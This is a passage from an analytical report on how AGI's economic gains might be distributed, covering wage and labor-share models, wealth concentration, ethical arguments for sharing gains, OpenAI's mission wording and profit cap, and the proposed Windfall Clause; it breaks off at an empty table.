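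AGI would probably make this surplus much larger, since a more capable assistant is worth more and competition could keep its price low. But people can't pay rent with the surplus they get from a free chatbot. Most people need wages for that, and AGI could differ most from earlier inventions in its effect on wages.

### Why wages might stop rising with output

Economists have worried about machines and wages for two centuries. In *Technology, Capital and Skills*, Krugman (2026) recalls that David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery would not harm workers, but had changed his mind by 1821. Wages still rose enormously over the long run. Machines took over some tasks, but people were still needed for others, so a country with more machines had more use for workers.

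The labor share is the part of national income that goes to workers. The rest goes to owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines, software and shares in companies. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites official figures showing that the US labor share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. If machines could do nearly every job, an employer could increase output by buying more machines without hiring anyone, and the labor share could fall much further.

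Suppose AGI doubles an economy's output from 100 to 200, but workers' share of it falls from 60% to 10%. Total wages would fall from 60 to 20, while owners' income would rise from 40 to 180. If these figures are adjusted for price changes, they already account for cheaper goods, and workers could buy only a third as much as before. With a 10% share, total wages would return to 60 only if output reached 600, six times its original level.

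A falling labor share doesn't always mean lower wages. In the same economy, a fall to 50% would leave workers with 100, up from 60. Autor and Kausik argue that rich countries have been in this position. The average wage equals the labor share multiplied by output per hour. Automation cuts the share but raises output, so wages rise if output grows proportionally more than the share falls. Using American data for 1954 to 2019, they estimate that a 1% fall in the labor share (from 60% to 59.4%, say) raises the average wage by 2.4%. They estimate that the falling share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth over that period, and that further automation would raise average wages in all twelve countries they studied.

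That is good evidence against treating the labor share as a measure of how workers are doing, but weaker evidence about AGI, because the estimates come from decades when the American labor share moved by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. In Autor and Kausik's theory, wages peak at some labor share between zero and one, and once the share drops below that level, further drops lower wages. The result also assumes competitive markets. If the labor share falls because a few companies have gained the power to overcharge, they expect wages to fall too.

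### Models of an economy with AGI

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe the conditions under which wages would collapse. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. As technology improves, machines take over tasks further up the ranking. Production needs some of every task, so people who do the tasks machines can't yet do are scarce and well paid. Eventually there are too few of those tasks to occupy everyone, so some people have to do work that machines also do, and wages fall to the cost of using a machine instead.

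More machines delay that moment because they raise demand for the tasks that only people can do. Wages therefore depend on whether automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh simulated this under four assumptions. They based their dates for AGI on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 estimate that it was 5 to 20 years away.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
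|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise almost in step with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

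With the numbers chosen for the paper's model, full automation leaves the wage at a little over a third of its starting level, while output eventually grows by 18% a year. Wages rise along with everything else if AI also speeds up research, but they do worse if minerals or energy run short. Societies could also keep wages up by reserving enough jobs, such as judge and priest, for people.

The model has one household, which does all the work and owns all the capital. That household grows rich even when its wage collapses, so the simulations can't show what happens to people who own nothing.

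Pascual Restrepo is more hopeful about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). Restrepo, a Yale economist, discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. In his model, computers can in principle do any work, but computing power is limited at any moment. Workers are worth the computing power they save, so their wages settle at or below the cost of replacing them with machines. That cost stops rising while computing power and output continue to grow, so labor's share of income falls toward zero.

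Even so, Restrepo proves that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. Suppose some workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things the old way. They could earn at least their old wages there, so in a competitive economy they would work elsewhere only if it paid at least as much. Workers as a group therefore can't lose, though individuals can, especially if a sudden advance makes their skill replaceable.

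The proof requires that people and computing power be the only scarce resources. Workers in the zone would also need land, energy and tools, which AGI companies would be bidding for too. This is the main reason the two models disagree. Workers in Korinek and Suh's economy start out with plenty of machinery, but once machines can do every task, the cost of renting it roughly triples, so working the old way pays less than it used to. Restrepo acknowledges the problem but expects AGI to expand the supply of energy and other scarce resources too.

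One host of the podcast *Justified Posteriors* thought there was a 70% chance that real wages would be higher a century after AGI, and raised his estimate to 71% after discussing the paper. His co-host remained agnostic. Their reactions suggest that a model can do little to settle the question.

Evidence from the job market is just as hard to interpret. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* by the news site Axios. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, mostly because employers stopped hiring rather than because they laid people off. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period. The researchers name AI as a possible cause, but higher interest rates and a correction after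 the 2021 hiring boom could have produced a similar pattern. The figures fit an early stage of the gloomy scenarios but don't yet favor them over a normal shift between occupations.

### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to capital, who benefits depends on who owns it. The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth becomes ever more concentrated unless wars or taxes interrupt the process. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel say they think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so when the rich accumulated more capital, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that can work without people would remove this correction. The share of income going to capital, historically between 20% and 40% in rich countries, would then approach 100%.

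Their forecast of extreme inequality also depends on the rich continuing to save more and earn higher returns than others, and on governments redistributing little. American wealth is already distributed more unequally than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means that everyone has the same amount and 1 means that one person has everything, income scores 0.42 and wealth 0.75. Ownership of shares in listed companies scores above 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. If wealth stayed distributed as it is now and all income came from it, the score for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income score recorded for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

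Ordinary savers have also had less access to young companies. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anthropic widened access by selling shares to the public in November 2026, but early investors had already made most of their gains, and people without savings could not take part.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), Brian Albrecht, also an economist, objects that a labor share of zero is an extreme case. He accepts that AI could raise capital's share to 60% or 70%. For that share to reach 100%, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing without limit. Investors will fund unlimited growth only if the return always exceeds what they lose as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, plus a reward for waiting. Albrecht suggests that this loss might be 30% a year, because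 rapid progress makes last year's chips obsolete. With 3% added for waiting, every new machine would have to return more than 33% a year, however many already existed.

Korinek and Suh's simulated economy would pass this test because its capital returns 50% a year after full automation. But they chose that number for illustration, and nobody knows the real one. Albrecht's point makes it less certain that labor's share would fall to zero, but workers could still lose income. If capital's share settled at 70%, labor's share would fall from 60% to 30%, and output would have to double just to keep total wages the same.

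He also disputes Trammell and Patel's remedy, a global tax on capital with higher rates for larger fortunes. Albrecht replies that people would save less if governments taxed the returns, so companies would have fewer machines, and wages would fall as long as production still required both machines and workers. His objection is more about which tax to use than whether taxes could spread the gains. In the example of doubled output, a transfer of 22% of the owners' income would bring workers back to 60. Governments might have far more to tax in an economy with AGI than they do today, but they would have to collect it from people who can move their capital abroad and may have great political influence.

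Other critics think this picture leaves out the more important dangers. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that it assumes people would still own and control capital when machines did everything better than they could. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that such capable AI would still obey today's property laws. Mowshowitz also doubts that inequality would matter much if everyone were rich. He thinks a very small tax would make every living person wealthy, if someone could still enforce it.

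### Countries without much capital

A tax in California doesn't help someone in Malawi. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import modern equipment and make their underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect AGI to end this. If machines don't need workers, a large, low-wage workforce would no longer attract investment, and each country's relative income would roughly reflect how much capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own much of what poor countries have.

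So far, access is uneven as well. HSBC finds that personal use of AI is about as common in Europe as in the United States but far less common in much of Asia, and it expects consumers in developed markets to gain far more than those in emerging ones. Cheap and downloadable models may narrow that gap, since a village clinic can use a chatbot it could not have afforded to develop. The clinic would still need electricity, an internet connection or a computer that can run the model, and a model that works well in the local language. If its patients lost the export jobs that had been raising their incomes, cheaper advice would make up for only part of the loss.

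## Does a need for care create a duty to share the gains?

The need for extra care in developing AGI doesn't settle whether anyone owes a share of the gains to patients in a Malawian village, who could end up worse off even if AGI never malfunctioned. A laboratory that stores smallpox has to take extraordinary precautions, but that duty alone doesn't entitle the public to part of its income. An argument that AGI's benefits belong to everyone because it is too consequential for ordinary development needs a further premise about who has a claim to the gains, and why.

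The word "consequential" covers both great danger and great wealth, which obscures the gap between a need for care and a duty to share the gains. The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) quotes Altman saying in 2020 that a successful AGI company might capture "the light cone of all future value in the universe", which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". He was objecting to the size of the fortune, so his objection would apply however safely the company had made it.

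In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. None of their five arguments starts from the technology's dangers. They open with the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who invented obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations. Volvo, by contrast, let every carmaker use its 1959 three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Neither invention threatened the public. The Chamberlens' secrecy was wrong because sharing the forceps would have saved many mothers and babies.

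### Payment for bearing the risk

The danger of AGI supports sharing its gains if people are owed something for the risks they bear. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk from a superintelligent machine, so they think fairness entitles her to a commensurate share of the benefits if all goes well. Under their "Risk Compensation Principle", policymakers should consider paying people for exposure to a risk, especially when nobody could compensate them afterwards because the victims would be dead or the company would be bankrupt.

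On this principle, what a company owes depends on the risk it imposes, not the profit it makes. In the earlier invented example, a release carried a 2% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, and the company could pay for only $100 billion of the damage. Other people's expected loss is therefore $98 billion, or about $12 for each of 8 billion people. The release also brings each person benefits worth $5, so the company owes each of them about $7. That comes to $58 billion, so a company expecting to earn $10 billion would cancel the release. If it cut the risk to 0.1%, the expected loss would fall to about 61 cents per person. The $5 benefit would more than cover that, and the company would owe nothing, even if it went on to earn trillions.

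The sums are much larger when people risk their lives. Someone who wants $1,000 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would, at the same rate, want $100,000 to accept a 1 in 100 chance. Paying everyone in the world $100,000 would cost about $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year. At that level of risk, the principle supports not building the system more strongly than it supports sharing the profits.

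Bostrom and colleagues also warn that making innovators pay for the risks they impose, without crediting them for the good they do others, could discourage useful experiments. Counting the $5 benefit addresses that worry but also reduces the girl's claim.

### A debt to public research and human writing

Another possible premise is that AI companies are using something that belongs to everyone. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) observes that generative AI draws its value from training data that people produced over centuries, and it presents profit-sharing partly as a way to acknowledge that work. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh make a related argument about the "global tree of knowledge", their name for the collective practice of creating knowledge. The idea has some support in Article 27 of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gives everyone a right "to share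 in scientific advancement and its benefits". René Cassin, who helped draft the declaration, regarded science as a common heritage.

But every inventor inherits knowledge. Engineers use Newton's mechanics without paying for it, and authors don't normally get a share of what their readers later earn. The debt to each person also differs, since a translator with many translations in a training set has contributed far more than a child who has never published anything.

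Unlike a bridge, AI can compete with the people whose work went into it, which gives the translator a good claim to payment. Seger and colleagues mention that developers could buy licenses for training data, but they consider it an open question how to pay people for the value a model keeps producing after training. Nobody can trace each answer back to millions of authors, many of them dead or anonymous. A general profit-sharing scheme might pay people without that tracing. This is a practical reason to pay everyone, but it doesn't show that everyone has earned an equal amount.

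### What an extra dollar is worth

An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who is richer. In a common simple model, its value is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar is worth a thousand times as much to someone living on $1,000 a year as to someone living on $1 million. One person in ten lives on less than $3 a day, so AGI's gains would do far more good if they went to the poorest people than if they stayed with billionaires.

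But the same reasoning applies to fortunes made from oil or perfume, so it doesn't explain why AGI companies in particular should share. Heavy redistribution might also discourage the investment that produces the gains. Bostrom and colleagues reply that AGI could make generosity very cheap. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of output would pay everyone $40,000 a year. That growth would require about six doublings. Output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years over the past century, a pace at which six doublings would take two centuries, but they expect growth to be much faster with superintelligent AI. In such a world, they argue, it might not matter much whether an extremely rich country gave away 0.1% or 10% of its income, as long as it gave something.

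Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on the widely shared idea that people ought to do something extraordinarily good when they would lose little by doing so. They acknowledge that AGI is expensive to build, but they think the expense is small compared with the possible gains. Some philosophers reject that comparison and count only what the giver loses. Both views are compatible with a generous minimum for everyone. Their argument from human rights also supports only a minimum, because the claim ends once people's basic needs are met. Their argument from luck supports more than that, because they consider unchosen inequality unfair in itself. For example, a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country.

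Self-interest could lead to a similar conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues argue that as long as nobody knows who will develop AGI, most people would do well to agree in advance to share some of the gains, much as they buy insurance. The argument was more persuasive in 2016 than it is in December 2026, when a few companies are well ahead and their stockholders have less reason to insure against losing.

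### Power and acceptance

Very large fortunes can also buy influence over everyone else. Bostrom and colleagues describe several ways AGI might concentrate power. Income could shift from workers to owners, the first developer could gain a lead nobody can reverse, and automated policing could let a regime survive without support from the public or even other elites. They suggest that most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Altman promises that OpenAI will resist such a consolidation of power "in the hands of the few".

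Cash payments may be the wrong remedy for concentrated power. Competition law, limits on political donations and independent courts restrict power directly, whereas people who live on a monthly payment depend on whoever sends it. But those restrictions need someone strong enough to enforce them. Workers have often had leverage because they could strike, and they would lose it if machines did their jobs. Widely spread ownership might then be one of the few checks left. The argument from power therefore supports giving people shares and votes more than giving them cash.

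The remaining premise is that a project affecting everyone needs everyone's acceptance. Nobody could obtain each person's consent, but Seger and colleagues propose a more achievable standard, legitimacy, which they describe as acceptance that a decision was fair and well considered, even by people who disagree with it. One method is an assembly chosen by lot, whose members hear from experts before deciding. Seger and colleagues report that Meta has run such a process on a nearly global scale.

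A fair process might not lead to sharing the gains. An assembly could ban AGI, or allow it under strict safety rules and let the founders keep the profits. The need for acceptance gives people a right to take part in the decision, and they would get a share of the gains only if they insisted on one. Because people have this right, a company can't replace the process by announcing generous terms of its own.

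### What founders and investors have earned

Founders and investors can object to all five premises on the grounds that they took the financial risk. Founders gave up years of their lives, and investors paid for computers and salaries knowing they might lose everything. Venture investors also rely on rare successes to cover many losses. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may be entitled to a return for their effort.

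That justifies a large return, but not an unlimited one. Any return beyond what it took to persuade people to invest didn't help build the system. But nobody knows the right amount beforehand, and a cap set too low would leave good projects without money. Luck matters too, as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh point out with the example of penicillin, discovered in a stray Petri dish. If a rival would have built the same AGI three months later, the winner has brought it forward by three months and can hardly claim credit for its whole value. Investors might answer that the rival was also working for a reward.

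If taking a risk earns a reward, the girl in Azerbaijan has earned one too, although she didn't choose her risk. Investors can fairly reply that their money helped build the system and her exposure to the risk did not. That is a good reason to treat them differently, by giving investors a return on their investment and compensating her for the risk.

What investors have earned also depends on what they agreed to. When OpenAI took on investors in 2019, the investors and employees signed agreements that put its Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". They could not fairly have complained if OpenAI had held them to those agreements.

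### Access, income, ownership and a say

In 2018, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, raised the questions of who owns the technology, who gets it and where the dollars go. "We think it belongs to everyone," he said, according to *Not for Private Gain*. His answer runs together several things that a company could provide separately:

- **Access** means being able to use the technology.
- **Income** means receiving money that it earns.
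- **Ownership** means holding property in it, such as a share that can be kept or sold.
- **A say** means having some influence over how people build and use it.

Seger and colleagues similarly divide what companies call "democratizing" AI into democratizing its use (access), development (a chance to help build it), profits (income) and governance (a say). They don't list ownership separately, perhaps because an ordinary share combines a claim on profits with a vote. A company can separate the two, as Anthropic does with its different classes of stock.

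The table shows four invented arrangements, each of which a company could describe as benefiting everyone.

| Arrangement | Access | Income | Ownership | A say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A free assistant for everyone, with all profits going to a thousand people | Yes | No | No | No |
| Equal dividends for everyone from a system that nobody outside the company can use or influence | No | Yes | No | No |
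| One share for everyone, with no vote and no dividends | No | Only from selling it | Yes | No |
| A world assembly that lets only licensed scientists use the system and gives everyone the medicines they discover | No | No | No | Yes |

Suppose the free assistant is worth $1,000 a year to each of 8 billion users and earns $1 trillion a year in profit. The users receive $8 trillion of the $9 trillion in total benefits, but each of the thousand owners receives $1 billion, a million times as much as each user. The owners could also withdraw the assistant or start charging for it, and users who had come to depend on it would have no vote.

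Equal dividends would do much more for someone who had lost a job. But the recipients couldn't stop the company from taking a reckless risk, and might be reluctant to try, since their income would depend on the system running. Shares without votes would leave the same people in control, and anyone short of money would probably sell early and miss the later gains.

The world assembly is closest to the view of Seger and colleagues, who put governance first because access and profit-sharing are good only if they suit the people affected. Their example is an AI drug-discovery tool, which someone could also use to discover poisons. Everyone might need the drugs but few people need the tool itself, so restricting the tool's use could be the better way to spread the benefit.

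Putting governance first raises the question of whose votes count. Seger and colleagues note that existing democratic institutions can make decisions only within democratic countries. American voters could approve a plan that paid every American well and gave nothing to Azerbaijan. The arguments from risk and from poverty both apply to the whole world, so giving the people of only one country a say would not be enough.

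### How OpenAI's promise changed

As a nonprofit, OpenAI has to describe its mission in an annual tax return. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the wording from 2016 to 2024 and noted that the tax authorities can use the mission statement to judge whether a nonprofit is keeping to its purpose.

| Tax year | Wording or change |
|---|---|
| 2016 | The goal is to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return, with AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible" |
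| 2018 | OpenAI drops the lines about working within a larger community and sharing its plans openly |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | It promises to develop safe AI itself, where it had promised to help the world do so |
| 2022 | It adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | It replaces the entire statement with one sentence, which says that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

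Commentators focused on the loss of "safely" from OpenAI's mission. Ebrahim, the scholar who spotted it, argued in *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders?* that it would be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for a goal their mission no longer mentioned. The same argument applies to equality. The promise to distribute benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible lasted from 2016 until OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023. "Evenly" was the only word in the statement about how one person's share should compare with another's. It is missing from the return for 2024, which Altman signed in November 2025, about three weeks after the recapitalization.

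The change may be less dramatic than it looks. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". OpenAI had already used the new sentence in its 2018 Charter and its articles of incorporation. The older promise had not prevented uneven gains, because OpenAI had given investors and employees financial stakes while that promise was in force. In both its 2023 and 2024 returns, OpenAI described access much more than income. In the first, it reported $2.6 million in grants and listed free access to ChatGPT among its achievements. In the second, it still spoke of making AI's benefit "widely available", and gave the free release of a model as its example.

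Saying "all of humanity" instead of "humanity" specifies who must benefit but not by how much. If AGI produced gains of $8 trillion a year, a company could benefit everyone by giving one dollar to each of 8 billion people and still leave nearly $8 billion for each of a thousand owners.

The phrase also doesn't specify what counts as a benefit. A translator who loses $30,000 a year in pay and gains a free assistant worth $1,000 has received something from AGI but is $29,000 worse off. On a looser reading, humanity only has to gain in total, even if millions of people lose. It is also unclear whether an opportunity is enough. Altman expects people with easy access to AI to find new ways of creating value, whereas Gabriel and Kasirzadeh insist that people must end up better off.

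Another route is philanthropy. In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, says the OpenAI Foundation will use the value of its shares to help cure diseases and make society more resilient to AI. A cure could be worth far more to a villager than a small dividend. But about three-quarters of any rise in the company's value goes to other stockholders, and the villager has no say in which diseases the foundation tackles. A firmer promise would specify the amount, the recipients and who could enforce it. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies pledge part of any extraordinary profits in advance. It includes a formula for the amount and calls for whoever distributes the money to be accountable.

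## How were caps on profit supposed to share the gains?

In 2019, two groups tried to decide in advance how much of an AI fortune should go to the public. OpenAI limited what its investors could earn and assigned everything above the limit to its nonprofit. The Windfall Clause proposed that any AI company pledge part of its profits if those profits became large compared with the world economy. OpenAI kept its limit for six years and then gave its nonprofit ordinary shares instead.

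### OpenAI's limit on returns

By 2019, OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computers and staff. OpenAI (2019) announced that it had created a company, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money while the nonprofit's board stayed in control. The first investors included the venture capital firm Khosla Ventures and the charitable foundation of LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

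Each investor negotiated a limit on returns in advance, and employees' stakes had limits too. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. OpenAI justified the high multiple by the risk early investors were taking, and expected later investors to accept lower multiples.

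In Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023), Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, compared this stake to a bond. A bond disappears once the borrower has paid it off, whereas an ordinary share is a permanent claim on profits. He said OpenAI would become a nonprofit again after it had paid its investors and employees. He thought this might happen around the time AI was causing great economic disruption, when the change would be most useful.

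The nonprofit was last in line for the money. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, set out the order of payment from documents that *Fortune* had seen:

1. The first investors recover the money they put in.
2. Microsoft takes 75% of profits until it has recovered its $13 billion.
3. Microsoft takes 49% until it has made a profit of $92 billion. Other investors and employees also take 49%, until they have earned about $150 billion.
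4. When they reach those limits, their shares of the profits pass to the nonprofit.

Suppose OpenAI made $10 billion a year in the third stage. Microsoft would get $4.9 billion, the other investors and employees would together get $4.9 billion, and the remaining $200 million would presumably go to the nonprofit. At that rate, Microsoft would reach its cap in about 19 years and the others in about 31. If profits were $200 billion a year, both would reach their caps within two years. The nonprofit's claim was therefore worth little unless OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. In 2022, OpenAI expected to lose $544.5 million on revenue of less than $30 million.

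Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, doubted from the start that the limit was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic", as she put it in a July 2019 email that GeekWire found among court documents. She noted that the limit was larger than 90% of public companies, and she expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing. The limit applied to returns on the investment, so it didn't cap what Microsoft could earn as a supplier.

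A limit on returns can also make investors more cautious. An investor who has nearly reached his $1 billion limit gains almost nothing from a risky release that might double the company's value, but he could lose a lot if it went wrong. An investor with ordinary shares would gain from the doubling. This effect is weak while profits are far below the limit, as OpenAI's always were. The nonprofit had the opposite incentive, since it would receive large sums only if the company did extraordinarily well.

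Later investors got different terms. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public evidence, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. It also cites 2023 reports in *The Information* and *The Economist* that the limit would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged. Ten such increases would raise a limit of 100 times to 619 times, so the $10 million investor could receive $6.2 billion, and 20 increases would raise that to $38 billion. A company that grew by less than 20% a year would fall further behind the limit each year, so this change could have left the nonprofit with nothing even after decades of large profits.

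### A pledge measured against the world economy

*The Windfall Clause*, by Cullen O'Keefe and five colleagues at Oxford, bases what a company owes on the size of its profits, regardless of how much anyone invested. A company would sign the clause before it had any serious prospect of a windfall. It would then owe a larger share of the profits in each higher bracket, as with income tax. The brackets are set relative to world output, so they grow with the economy.

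| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, which is 0.1% of world output. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, slightly less than a tenth of its profit.

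Under the clause, a company whose profit is below 1% of world output would give away very little. In a world economy of $120 trillion, a company with a profit of $1 trillion would give away $8.8 billion and keep more than 99%. Even in the top bracket, a company would keep half of every additional dollar, whereas OpenAI's investors would have kept nothing above their limits. The brackets therefore always leave a company with a reason to earn more. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted this partly to reduce the incentive to evade the pledge.

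They argue that signing early is cheap because a windfall is unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of reaching that $5 trillion and then owing the same amount every year, they put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. That was 60% more than the largest corporate donor, the drug company Gilead Sciences, had given in 2015. (Their assumptions, including a discount rate of 10% a year, seem to give about $1 billion, which doesn't change the point much.)

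O'Keefe and colleagues also use the pledge's low expected cost to answer the objection that directors can't give away stockholders' money. American courts allow directors wide discretion over donations, and judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it. They compare the pledge to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a company that investors had valued at $100 million earlier that year, but nobody knew in 2005 what the options would be worth.

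Keeping the promise would be the harder part, because a company has many ways to reduce its reported profit. If the company in the example spent $2.5 trillion of its $5 trillion profit on research and rented computers, its profit would halve, but its payment would fall from $488 billion to about $22 billion, because none of the remaining profit would reach the 20% bracket. Some of that spending might be sensible. A company could also pay high fees to an affiliate that had not signed, or move its AI business to a new company in another country. A well-drafted contract could cover affiliates and successors, but somebody would still have to sue, perhaps in a court with little power over a company that large. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that companies might use loopholes or break the promise, and that the clause probably can't solve this problem alone.

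It has not had a test. O'Keefe and colleagues named no signatory in 2019, and no frontier company is known to have signed since.

### When would companies sign?

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, found that companies could gain from pledging their profits if all of them did, although a company that pledges alone seems to put itself at a disadvantage. They started from an earlier model of an AI race, in which each company chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins. After a disaster, nobody gets anything.

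How much safety a company gives up depends on how much it minds losing, which is called "enmity", or e, in the model. If e is 0.5, a rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4 and accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If it chose more safety, its closest rival would find it worthwhile to give up safety to overtake it.

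Now suppose the winner has to give a fraction τ of the prize to good causes. Losing becomes less painful, because part of the prize goes to something the loser values. If d is how bad the companies consider the donation compared with a disaster, enmity in effect falls to:

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

If d is 0.2, a pledge of 65% lowers enmity enough for the leader to choose full safety. The leader gives away most of the money, but its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.87 (where 1 is winning safely and keeping everything) because it no longer faces a 60% chance of losing everything.

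Bova and colleagues found similar gains across a wide range of cases. When two competitors don't yet know which of them is ahead, both gain by pledging the whole windfall if d is at most about 0.4. The gains are larger when the race is more dangerous, for example because it has more competitors. Companies that signed early would usually still prefer the pledge to no pledge once they knew who was leading, though the leader would want a smaller one. A leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway has no reason to sign.

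The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. This protects a company from being the only one to give away its profits, but it also means one refusal can block the scheme. The companies also have to believe each other's promises, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

The result depends most on d, the companies' attitude to the donation. A company that cares only about its own profit gets nothing from either a donation or a disaster, so its d is 1. A pledge of any size then leaves enmity unchanged, and the companies take no more care than before. In this model, the clause works only for companies whose decision-makers would be fairly content to see the money go to a good cause, and an ordinary venture is less likely to have such decision-makers. The pledge also has to be large. O'Keefe and colleagues'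 brackets would take about 10% of a $5 trillion profit, and in the example above a 10% pledge would raise the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.44.

### Why OpenAI dropped its limit

Altman said in May 2025 that the profit cap suited a field with one dominant project but not one with many competitors. This makes sense given investors' bargaining power in each case. A dominant project could have made almost unlimited profits, and investors who wanted a share would have had to accept its terms. With several strong companies, competition should hold profits down, and investors can choose one that doesn't cap their returns.

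This explains OpenAI's difficulty raising money better than it explains why the public should receive less. If competition keeps profits below the cap, the cap takes nothing from investors. Removing it makes a difference only if profits turn out to be enormous despite the competition. But venture investors pay for that possibility, so even a cap OpenAI would probably never reach could put them off.

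Investors put considerable pressure on OpenAI to restructure. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* says investors in the two most recent funding rounds had reportedly obtained the right to reclaim their $26.6 billion if OpenAI didn't remove the nonprofit's control by certain deadlines. GeekWire reports that a further round, led by SoftBank, depended on OpenAI completing its recapitalization by the end of 2025. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) suggested that investors might have more reason than the public to welcome the new plan.

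Not For Private Gain (2025) put the objection to the attorneys general of California and Delaware that month. The letter also covered OpenAI's commitment that any AGI it built would belong to the nonprofit. It argued that giving up the two promises would transfer potentially extraordinary wealth and power "from the public to OpenAI's investors". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, recalls Greg Brockman saying that if OpenAI succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

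In exchange, the nonprofit received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion when the recapitalization closed in October 2025. Microsoft had roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. Early plans would have given the nonprofit only 10% to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain. The interview adds that the attorneys general, who also set conditions on control, hired their own financial advisers to check that the deal was fair.

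People could disagree about what was fair because estimates of OpenAI's value varied widely. GeekWire reports that during the negotiations Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at between $122 billion and $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. The final deal implied a value of $500 billion.

### Comparing the limit with the shares

Let V be the company's eventual total value, and C the most it could owe investors and employees under their caps. The nonprofit gets V − C under the old arrangement (or nothing if V is less than C) and 0.26V under the new one. These amounts are equal when V − C = 0.26V, or V = C/0.74. Above that value, the nonprofit gets more under the old arrangement.

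OpenAI has not published C. If C were $1 trillion, the two arrangements would pay the same when the company was worth about $1.35 trillion.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit under the limit | Nonprofit with 26% of the shares |
|---|---|---|
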